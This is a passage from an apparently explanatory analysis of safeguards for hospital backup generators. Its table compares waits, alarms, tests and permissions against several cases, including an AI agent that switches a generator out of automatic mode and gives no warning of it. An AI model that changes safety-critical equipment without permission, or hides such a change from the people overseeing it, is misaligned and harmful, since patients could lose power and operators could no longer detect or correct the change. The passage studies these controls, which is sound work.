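| 48-hour wait, then the change goes ahead | No help | No help | No help |
| 48-hour wait, then the change lapses | Prevents it, unless someone approves it unread | Someone may approve "room heater off" | No help |
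| "Not in automatic" alarm in the control room | Exposes it on day 3 | No help | Exposes it at once |
| Alarm for low coolant temperature | Helps only if the heaters also go off | Exposes it within hours | Helps only if the heaters also go off |
| Weekly test that simulates an outage | Exposes it on day 8 | May expose it, if the cold engines start late | Exposes it within a week |
| Warning from the agent itself | No help | No help | No help |
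| Rollback or shutdown | No help until someone notices | No help until someone notices | No help |

No single measure in the table covers all three cases. Withholding permission is the most dependable way to stop the agent, but it does nothing about the contractor. The two alarms together cover every case, as long as they get their readings from the generators and somebody responds. A hospital that could adopt only a few measures would do well to start with the permission and the two alarms, and keep its monthly test to catch flat batteries and other faults that those measures miss.

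An interlock could block remote commands that take a generator out of automatic mode but allow the operator to send one that puts it back. A technician working on the engine would need a lock on the generator itself that no remote command could override.

That remote command is also the only measure here that saves much time once the grid has failed. It would cut the earlier estimate of 11 minutes to just over five, but equipment with five minutes of battery would still lose power just before the generators came on.
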